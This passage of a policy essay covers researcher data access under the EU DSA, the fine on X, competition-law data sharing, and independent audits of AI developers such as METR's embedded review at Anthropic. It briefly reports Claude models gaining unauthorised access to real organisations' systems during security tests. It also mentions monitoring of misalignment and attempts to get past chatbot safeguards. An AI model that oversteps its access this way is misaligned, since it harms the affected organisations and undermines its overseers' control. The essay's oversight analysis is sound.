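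The first objection may cause more trouble because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data" (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). Annabell examined platforms' comments on a draft of the delegated act. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data for researchers, while Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw numerical datasets. Meta's position is hard to apply to the way companies store information, although it sounds reasonable. For example, if TikTok logs every view but has never counted views of deleted videos by country, it isn't obvious whether it "has" that count.

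Researchers also have to ask for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these don't have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't listed. Annabell found that the online clothes shop Zalando offered the widest range, including tests of new features and documents about moderation. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs.

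### Security requirements

The regulator sets the security conditions for each project. For less sensitive data, it can let the platform send copies to the researchers. For more sensitive data, it can require a secure environment like the one Meta uses. The platform or another organisation can run this environment. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who uses the data and provide enough computing power for the project.

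Applicants who want personal data need a legal basis for using it under EU privacy law and an assessment of the risks to the people concerned. These requirements are reasonable when a dataset might show everything a person watched for six months.

The delegated act also protects researchers from some of the conditions platforms attach to their research APIs. Without the regulator's agreement, a platform can't restrict standard analysis software or make researchers refresh and delete their data in ways that may hinder their work. This would prevent problems like the shrinking datasets researchers get from TikTok's API. But the protection applies only to data obtained under paragraph 4, so it doesn't affect TikTok's 30-day refresh rule for public data.

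### No documented approvals

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications under paragraph 4, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

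Regulators had still approved no applications for non-public data by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). It contains notes on a talk that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave that day at a conference in Hamburg.

On the day the rules took effect in October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based campaign group, announced that it was requesting data from Google about how many people still visit websites after seeing an AI summary in their search results. Publishers and Reddit would also like to know this, since it bears on how much those summaries cost them. Some accounts describe the group as already using the access these rules provide, but its press release shows only that it applied. AlgorithmWatch did not report receiving any data, and the later statements from the Commission official and Weller rule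 out an earlier approval.

It is therefore likely that nobody has received non-public data under paragraph 4 as of December 2026. The evidence is almost three months old, so a regulator could have approved an application since Weller's talk.

This evidence does not give a meaningful refusal rate, because the TikTok application is the only refusal with a detailed public account and most of the 49 applications were still under review in May. But the ordinary 80-day limit had run out for all 49 by the time of the talk. Regulators must have refused each application, extended its deadline or treated it as incomplete, unless the applicant withdrew. Requiring several rounds of correspondence before approving anything may be careful, but it means researchers cannot yet rely on the system for data.

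### The fine on X

The Commission has made more progress on access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access under paragraph 12. The rest was for X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its records of advertising.

The reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision as evidence of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) summarizes the decision. For the first five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later had three employees working on them part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but expected them to reply within two weeks.

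In May 2024, X's acceptance rate was 4.7%. This figure covers a single month, though it has since been used to describe X's behaviour in general. The figures for most other months are redacted in the published decision. In a small later survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, X had accepted half of the applications it had decided on.

The Commission also settled, for its own purposes, several questions about what paragraph 12 requires:

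- Access should be free. X had been steering rejected applicants towards its paid API.
- Researchers don't need to belong to an institution or live in the EU.
- They can collect posts from other parts of the world if this helps them understand a risk in the EU.
- X's terms can't forbid qualifying researchers from scraping public data.

The right to scrape could matter most. A platform's terms already can't override the EU copyright exception for research, but that exception covers only research organisations and cultural institutions, while Article 40(12) of the DSA also covers researchers with no such affiliation. Under the Commission's reading of the DSA, a qualifying researcher can start scraping without asking first. X may still block the scraper, and the researcher would then have to show that the project qualifies, but that is a much smaller burden than waiting months for an API key.

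X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court. The US government says it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If the court annuls the part of the fine about researchers, platforms could again argue that they may charge for access or prohibit scraping.

X has meanwhile agreed on a plan to comply, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Marsh and Seiling write that the plan had to include free API access, a way to request larger quotas, looser eligibility rules and an end to the ban on scraping by researchers. The approval shows that the Commission found X's promises adequate, but not whether X now accepts more applications. Bruns notes that platforms have to report how many requests they receive and approve, which will make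 this easier to check in future.

### Meta, TikTok and the courts

Meta and TikTok face similar complaints. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that both had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. The companies can respond before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but a company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as the Chinese shopping site AliExpress did.

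The Commission's summary of its enforcement in May 2026 mentioned a fine for X but no decision against Meta or TikTok. Both companies run research APIs that have given some people useful data, so the cases against them are less clear-cut than X's. Those cases could also be more useful, because they may establish how complete and reliable the data has to be.

Researchers can sometimes get access through the courts instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, asked X for posts about the 2026 Hungarian election, and X refused. On 17 February a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give DRI free use of its API, without the usual quotas, until 30 June.

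Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain that this mattered because the court treated paragraph 12 as a right that researchers hold themselves, so they can sue when a platform ignores it. The court also allowed DRI to sue in Germany instead of Ireland, where X has its EU base and lawsuits are expensive. All three worked for DRI or the legal charity that supported it, so they have reason to emphasise the victory, but they acknowledge that this was an emergency ruling and that other German courts don't have to follow it.

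The case also shows how much persistence a lawsuit requires. DRI had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. In the Hungarian case it set X strict deadlines, lost in the lower court and then won on appeal. A doctoral student whose application X ignores is unlikely to do the same. Peers wrote in an October 2026 update to a guide to the DSA that EU case law had still not settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in court.

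### What changes for Reddit researchers

The Commission added Reddit to the list of very large platforms on 31 August 2026, when it had 57.2 million monthly users in the EU. According to Slaughter and May, Reddit must comply with the extra duties by January 2027.

The timing helps researchers, because Reddit will begin removing unregistered programs from its API that same month and will close public access in March. Before the designation, Reddit could decide which academics to admit. Qualifying researchers will now have a legal claim to its public posts and can apply to a regulator for non-public data, such as records of what moderators removed.

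Reddit doesn't have to keep its current API open to everyone. It could build a separate research service, which might be worse, or let approved researchers scrape the site. The new right also won't cover everything people did with the old API. A team studying advice about boilers would struggle to connect its work to a systemic risk, and a volunteer who runs a spam-removal bot isn't doing research. The designation gives Google and OpenAI no new rights, so Reddit can go on selling them licences.

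Reddit's move towards logged-in use is likely to lead to a dispute. Paragraph 12 covers "publicly accessible" data, and Alvarado Rincón and colleagues list the limits of that phrase among the open questions. Reddit could argue that a thread is no longer public once people need an account to read it. That argument looks weak because the Commission applied paragraph 12 to posts on X, which also hides many pages from people without accounts.

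### Rights for commercial rivals

Unlike the DSA, competition law lets rivals use a company's data to compete with it. But this usually requires proof that the company is dominant, or at least exceptionally large.

The main American example is a court order against Google. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. OpenAI had asked for access to Google's search results in 2024, and Google had refused.

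Part of the data is a one-time snapshot of Google's search index. The snapshot contains the addresses of web pages and limited information about them, such as when Google last crawled them. A new search engine could use the addresses to find pages, but it would still have to fetch them itself, and many sites would block it. The snapshot would also start going out of date immediately.

The other part, data about what people search for and click on, is probably more valuable. When thousands of people search for "noisy boiler" and choose the fourth result, Google learns that it should rank that result higher. A rival with few users can't collect enough clicks to learn this, however many pages it crawls.

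Both sides appealed in early 2026, and Google asked the judge to pause the data sharing in the meantime. Google argues that rivals could use the data to copy its work and that sharing users' searches threatens their privacy.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data on searches, rankings, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Rivals can get this data without first winning a lawsuit. The Act calls companies with such duties "gatekeepers", a term it reserves for large firms that the European Commission has designated.

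Anonymising the data can remove much of its value. Google's first version of the dataset included only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that this left out about 99% of distinct searches. As a potential customer, DuckDuckGo had an interest in getting more data, but its complaint makes sense because a small search engine already sees plenty of common searches, such as "weather". It needs Google's data for the unusual searches, which are also the most likely to identify someone.

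In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the DMA to specify what data Google must share and whether companies that run AI chatbots can receive it. Its later decision to class ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA doesn't settle whether those companies are eligible, because the DSA is a separate law with a different purpose.

These measures could weaken Google's hold on search, one of the most likely chokepoints in AI, but they do not help a developer that wants to train on Reddit's comments or a newspaper's archive. The Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X as a gatekeeper, so X can refuse to supply data to AI companies without breaching the DMA.

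### Regulators as second gatekeepers

Under paragraph 12, the platform still acts as gatekeeper, but a researcher it refuses can complain to the regulator, go to court or, in the Commission's view, scrape the data. How much these options help depends on the researcher's resources. Coimisiún na Meán says it can't request public data on a researcher's behalf, so researchers without lawyers or programmers still depend largely on the platform's willingness to grant access.

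Paragraph 4 makes the national regulators a second gatekeeper, and a "major" one according to Bruns's notes, because they examine applications so closely. The platform can no longer choose who studies it, but it still knows far more than anyone else about what data exists, and researchers depend on it to deliver that data.

A regulator is a better gatekeeper than a platform in some important ways. It doesn't lose money or face embarrassment when researchers find something wrong with TikTok, and it has to apply published conditions and give reasons. X often asked applicants for more information about one point and then rejected them on another, whereas Goanta and Iamnitchi received five specific objections from a regulator that they could try to address. They also defend a strict process, arguing that people would rightly object if regulators handed out such sensitive data without safeguards.

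The strictness favours large, well-funded universities. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their institution's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Researchers at different universities may also need a contract that divides responsibility for a data leak. Someone comparing TikTok with Instagram has to make two applications. Because most platforms have their EU base in Ireland, a staff shortage at the Irish regulator can delay research across the EU.

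Political pressure is another danger. The agency that approves a study of election interference can later end the researchers' access if it finds they no longer meet the conditions. There is no evidence that the Irish regulator has misused this power, and it must hear the researchers' side before ending access. But the agency would be an obvious target for pressure from a government that disliked research into its own online propaganda.

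For now, delay is the bigger problem. X approved no applications for public data in the first five months, and regulators had approved none for non-public data after almost 11 months. Some delay was inevitable in a new legal procedure, and later applications should be easier once the first approvals show what is acceptable. Regulators could speed this up by publishing model applications and approving secure systems that many projects can share.

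Other countries are considering similar rights. In the US, senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a system of researcher access, but the government has not yet done so.

In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes proposals from a British taskforce whose research report she led. The taskforce wants an independent body to handle access to non-public data, but accepts that setting it up will take time. It also recommends clearer legal protection for scraping in the public interest and easier ways for people to donate their own data. Both would let some research go ahead without a platform's permission or a regulator's approval of each project.

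## Independent auditing when the AI developer holds the data

AI developers are also data holders. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models (the numbers that training produces), the training text, their users' conversations and the results of their own tests. Anyone checking a developer's claims about a model needs some of this material, and the developer usually decides who gets it. Even in an independent audit, where the examiners are outside the company's control, the company may still limit what they see.

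### What an auditor may need

Each kind of data can answer a question that the others can't.

| Data | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the finished product | How does ChatGPT answer a new question about tomorrow's election? |
| Weights | Does a model that refuses to explain something dangerous actually know it? |
| Training data | Did the developer train the model on the questions in a published test? |
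| Conversation logs | How often do users ask for medical advice, and what answers do they get? |
| Internal test and incident records | When did the company learn about a problem, and what did it do? |

An auditor with a model's weights can run the model but won't see what the finished product does, because the company adds filters, hidden instructions and tools such as web search. The weights do allow more intrusive tests. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor can train the refusals away and ask again. A developer can also keep the weights and give the auditor access to a version without the refusals, but the auditor then has to trust that the two versions are otherwise the same.

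Auditors most need access to training data when judging test scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in a published maths test. An auditor could give it the first half of each question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it has probably memorised the test, but failing to do so doesn't rule out that the questions were in the training data. Searching the data would settle most cases, though a search for exact wording would miss translations and paraphrases.

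Conversation logs record how people use a model. If one conversation in 100,000 encourages a delusion, a random sample of a million should contain about ten. An auditor who invents prompts might produce such a conversation on the first try, but would not learn from it how common such conversations are among users.

Internal records can reveal events that no outside test would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January. Staff found these in August 2026 only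 because they were collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan's first stage flagged. An outside check of Claude's review would be valuable, since the company relied on its own model to find that model's misconduct.

### How developers control access

Most outsiders study a model by sending it prompts through a website or a paid API, so they need an account. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, automatically collecting answers from the website, or training competing models on the answers. A researcher who tests whether a disguised request can get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot may break the first rule, and one who records 10,000 answers from the website may break the second.

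The usual penalty is a suspended account. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney suspended Southen's account, then a second one.

Developers can also withdraw the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, counted about 100 papers that had used it. The shutdown would have made those experiments impossible to repeat. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers it approved.

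OpenAI's programme for researchers gives successful applicants API credit. This helps university groups with little money, but it gives them access only to the model's outputs. To get the other kinds of data, outsiders generally need a private agreement with the developer, and the developer can then decide what they may publish.

### Protection for good-faith researchers

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, who also led *Consent in Crisis*, and more than 20 co-authors proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting flaws. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent body would vet researchers or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

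Developers give up little by promising not to sue, because they have rarely sued anyone for testing a model. Account suspensions are more common and harder to address, since a researcher and a criminal may send exactly the same prompts. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but it would bring back the delays that social media researchers have already experienced.

US researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks, to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, following the Copyright Office's view that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' terms and account bans. The Office was probably right about the cause, but the researchers still faced the same obstacles.

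OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have policies that protect people who report security flaws. These policies come from software security, so a study of racial bias or political slant may fall outside them. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a broader promise that covers AI research and that companies can choose to adopt.

Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agreed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agreed not to take legal action against these evaluators if the evaluators avoid harm and follow disclosure rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, but Meta refused. The companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves, so the code does little for someone testing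 a chatbot from an ordinary account.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Its unusually deep access to Anthropic grew over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR full and redacted drafts of its own report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

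In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's report also relied heavily on unpublished material, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

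The next review covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe was low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one. They were much less impressed by its safeguards. Examples found only in the unpublished version of the report led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to want outsiders to see such unpublished versions.

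### Six evaluators with staff-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and use some of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto publication of their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

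METR published the results of its most detailed investigation on 5 November. It had spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it received:

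- measurements from the main stages of training
- the computing power used in each area
- test scores for models the company hadn't released
- analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work
- forecasts for a future model

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor got permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on that question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that has made public promises about safety has an interest in the result of such a check, and outsiders can't do one without the company's cooperation.

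### What the redactions changed

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

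METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how much the company's methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

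The remaining evidence is a weaker basis for the estimate. It centres on a composite of many test scores, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical margin was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Someone with only the public figures could reasonably believe that the rate of improvement had doubled or that it had changed much less.

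METR had seen more evidence than it could publish, but readers can't tell how much that should reassure them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have drawn a different conclusion from it. The redactions also hid the bottlenecks, which matter for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR did describe the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on its judgment.

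In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the unpublished version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about 2" would have been much more informative.

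The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to warn of dangerous acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

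The November assessment provides some support for this. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, but it did receive free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

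Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place in banks, but Anthropic can end an evaluator's access, which a bank can't do to a supervisor. Gyges's claim that METR can't be a meaningful check is less convincing. Gyges made it in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR has since published several conclusions that were uncomfortable for the company. METR's May review had already called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. However, Anthropic might never have invited a harsher evaluator, so METR's record doesn't show how the company would treat one.

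Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. More evaluators would help most if two of them examined the same unpublished evidence and reported separately. Any disagreement would help readers judge how far to trust either evaluator, even with the evidence redacted.

### Reasons for secrecy

Users' privacy is the best reason for withholding conversation logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing a username doesn't help much if the message contains the person's name and employer. But privacy doesn't require excluding every outsider. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a New York court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. An auditor who wants to count conversations about suicide could work on a secure system and take out only the totals. Privacy is little reason to withhold training measurements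 or staff estimates of how fast research is going, the kind of material METR couldn't publish.

Some information from audits could help people misuse models. Publishing a prompt that defeats a safeguard before the developer fixes the problem would be irresponsible, as would publishing the details of tests about biological weapons. Publishing test questions also makes them less reliable, because developers may then train on them, deliberately or not.

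Anthropic gave a different reason for its November redactions, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a serious argument, especially from a company that wants the industry to slow down. A method that doubles one developer's progress could do the same for its rivals. But redaction also protects the company's commercial advantage, so it would have had a motive to redact the material even if it posed no danger. Because Anthropic alone decides what to redact, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a redaction serves safety or commercial advantage. The argument would be more convincing if an outside body had to approve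 each redaction, or if the company promised to publish the material after a year or two, when rivals would gain less from it.

The risk of helping competitors is also a weak reason to withhold information from a public authority that must keep it confidential. Mowshowitz accepts that some redaction was necessary, but suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

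Some access to OpenAI's data may soon no longer require the company's consent. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive this status, which Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already held. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them (PPC Land, 2026).

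The extra duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* says January 2027. Researchers should be able to rely on the new rules from January.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks its service creates and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. The DSA entitles the auditors to the data they need, which gives them a firmer basis for access than METR has at Anthropic. But OpenAI will choose the audit firm, and the firm will check whether the company has followed the DSA, not whether its models are safe in general.

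Independent researchers will be able to use both routes in Article 40. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the public-data route will give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It is unclear what that includes, because ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user instead of showing everyone the same page. On a broad reading, researchers could send it thousands of questions before an election and record the answers and links, even if OpenAI's terms prohibit automated collection. On a narrow reading, they might get little more than conversations that users have shared publicly.

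Vetted researchers will be able to request non-public data through the Irish regulator. They might ask how often ChatGPT searches the web before answering questions about a candidate, which news sites it cites, or what OpenAI's own tests found about false answers. They could also request training data, since Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it affects the reliability of what users see. That would be a much harder request, because the researchers would have to show that they need the data to study a systemic risk, and OpenAI would certainly object that the data contains trade secrets. Regulators had not approved any request of this kind for any service by mid-September.

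### Whether ordinary chat is covered

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web while answering. But in many conversations it doesn't search and relies only on what the model learned in training.

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting for an example of where the Digital Services Act (DSA) may stop applying to ChatGPT. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply, but it may not if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Calling ChatGPT a platform would also have caused a problem with liability. The law shields platforms from liability for material their users upload, and OpenAI might have welcomed the suggestion that this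 covers ChatGPT's answers, which don't come from users.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for covering ordinary chat as well. The DSA requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. They also mention a precedent against this, the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging.

The case for including chat seems reasonable, because users have no practical way to tell where search ends. ChatGPT can look something up halfway through a conversation and use it in every later answer. Excluding chat would also leave out some of the most important research topics, such as whether long conversations worsen delusions. But neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question, so researchers planning to study such conversations can't yet count on access.

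### Training-data summaries and official evaluations

The EU's AI Act applies to AI models regardless of how people use them. Since August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models.

In the Commission's template, developers report the main public datasets they used, the names of their crawlers and when they ran, and whether they used customers' data or synthetic data. For scraped text, larger companies must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped. Developers report total size only in broad ranges, the highest of which is over 10 trillion tokens.

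This list is useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer relied heavily on its site, but much less useful to an auditor. If reddit.com appears on the list, the training data may or may not contain a thread that discusses the answers to a particular exam. A small medical site may not appear at all, even if the developer copied every page. The summaries can therefore help answer questions about types of sources, but not about whether a model saw a specific test item.

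The Commission can go much further. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

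An evaluator such as METR could therefore examine a model on the Commission's behalf, and the company couldn't lawfully revoke the evaluator's access for being critical. But the Act gives these powers only to the Commission, so a university team can't invoke them. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so the public might still see only the conclusions.

### How far the platform comparison goes

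Much of this resembles what happened to social media researchers. Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, much as X and TikTok chose which academics could use their data. OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex threatened to make earlier studies unrepeatable, as the end of free access to Twitter did. Data holders also make mistakes with their own data. Social Science One gave academics a Facebook dataset with half its contents missing, and Anthropic's first search for security incidents overlooked a set of transcripts. Neither Facebook nor Anthropic appears to have intended these omissions, so voluntary access can be unreliable even when the data holder means well.

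In some ways, auditors of AI models are better placed than social media researchers. An auditor can ask a chatbot about vaccines in a thousand ways and compare the answers, whereas a researcher can't make X's users post about them. A small team can also learn a lot from internal documents, while studies of how rumours spread need millions of posts and many research groups with different questions. AI developers therefore have a stronger case for restricting their most sensitive material to a few expert evaluators than platforms had for restricting access to public posts.

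Auditors have fewer alternatives when a developer refuses them access than researchers had when they were shut out of an API. Those researchers could try to scrape public pages, buy the data elsewhere or ask users to donate it. Users can donate their chatbot conversations too, but nobody outside the company has a copy of its unreleased models' test scores or its incident logs. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could keep testing the released models, but it couldn't repeat its November assessment.

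## Public leverage over frontier AI development

Public leverage is the ability of a government or other public body to influence AI development by granting, requiring or refusing access to data. A government that controlled data a developer needed could refuse access, or grant it only to companies that accept conditions such as outside testing. This might allow it to stop the developer from training its next model, whereas an outside evaluator can report that the developer is taking too much risk but can't stop the training.

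### Five premises

The argument that governments could steer frontier development this way has five premises:

1. Developers need certain data.
2. Identifiable holders control it.
3. Public authorities can direct those holders.
4. Developers can't get around a refusal by using copies or substitutes.
5. The restriction makes AI development less dangerous, rather than just deciding which companies succeed.

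All five conditions must hold for the same data, and the first two often conflict. Every language model developer needs ordinary writing, but it is spread across millions of websites. Data with a single holder, such as a hospital's records, usually matters for a narrower purpose.

Governments can most easily direct data holders that they own or fund. Private holders are harder to direct, especially in the US, where a ban on publishing lawful information could violate the First Amendment. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Many governments may also lack the institutions to direct data holders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found relatively stable arrangements for data governance in fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed, but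 this is only a rough guide because the indicator also covers supply-chain security and open-source software.

The fourth premise is demanding because one leak, or one willing supplier abroad, can be enough to defeat a restriction.

A restriction can also work as intended without satisfying the fifth premise. Suppose a government stopped all crawlers from collecting new web text for training. Companies with large archives could keep training models on them, while newcomers would struggle to start. The rule would protect the leading developers from competition without making their models any safer.

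### Proposals for governing training data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that governments have focused on computing power and tests of finished models while neglecting data. Tests can find dangerous knowledge only after a model has learned it, whereas removing the relevant material from the training data might prevent the model from learning it.

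Data holders can find it difficult to use their data as leverage. Besides being non-rival, data is often non-excludable, so its holder can't easily keep others from using it once it is online. Copies cost almost nothing, and a company can move them on a hard drive without anyone noticing.

Developers can also increasingly generate their own training data, and when they do, regulators have no supplier to inspect. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge couldn't generate data that teaches that knowledge. But an unregulated model in another country could, so rules on training data would need international support.

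They make five main proposals, none of which any government has adopted in full:

| Proposal | What it would involve | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Data producers put unique strings in dangerous documents, and developers discard any document that contains one | Voluntary use in files of AI test questions |
| Data filtering | Developers remove harmful material before training | Voluntary filtering by some developers |
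| Reporting | Developers and data vendors disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator | Public summaries in the EU and California |
| Data security | Developers and vendors protect their datasets and their methods of generating synthetic data | US government guidance |
| Customer checks | Vendors verify who is buying data and inform the government | US limits on selling sensitive personal data abroad |

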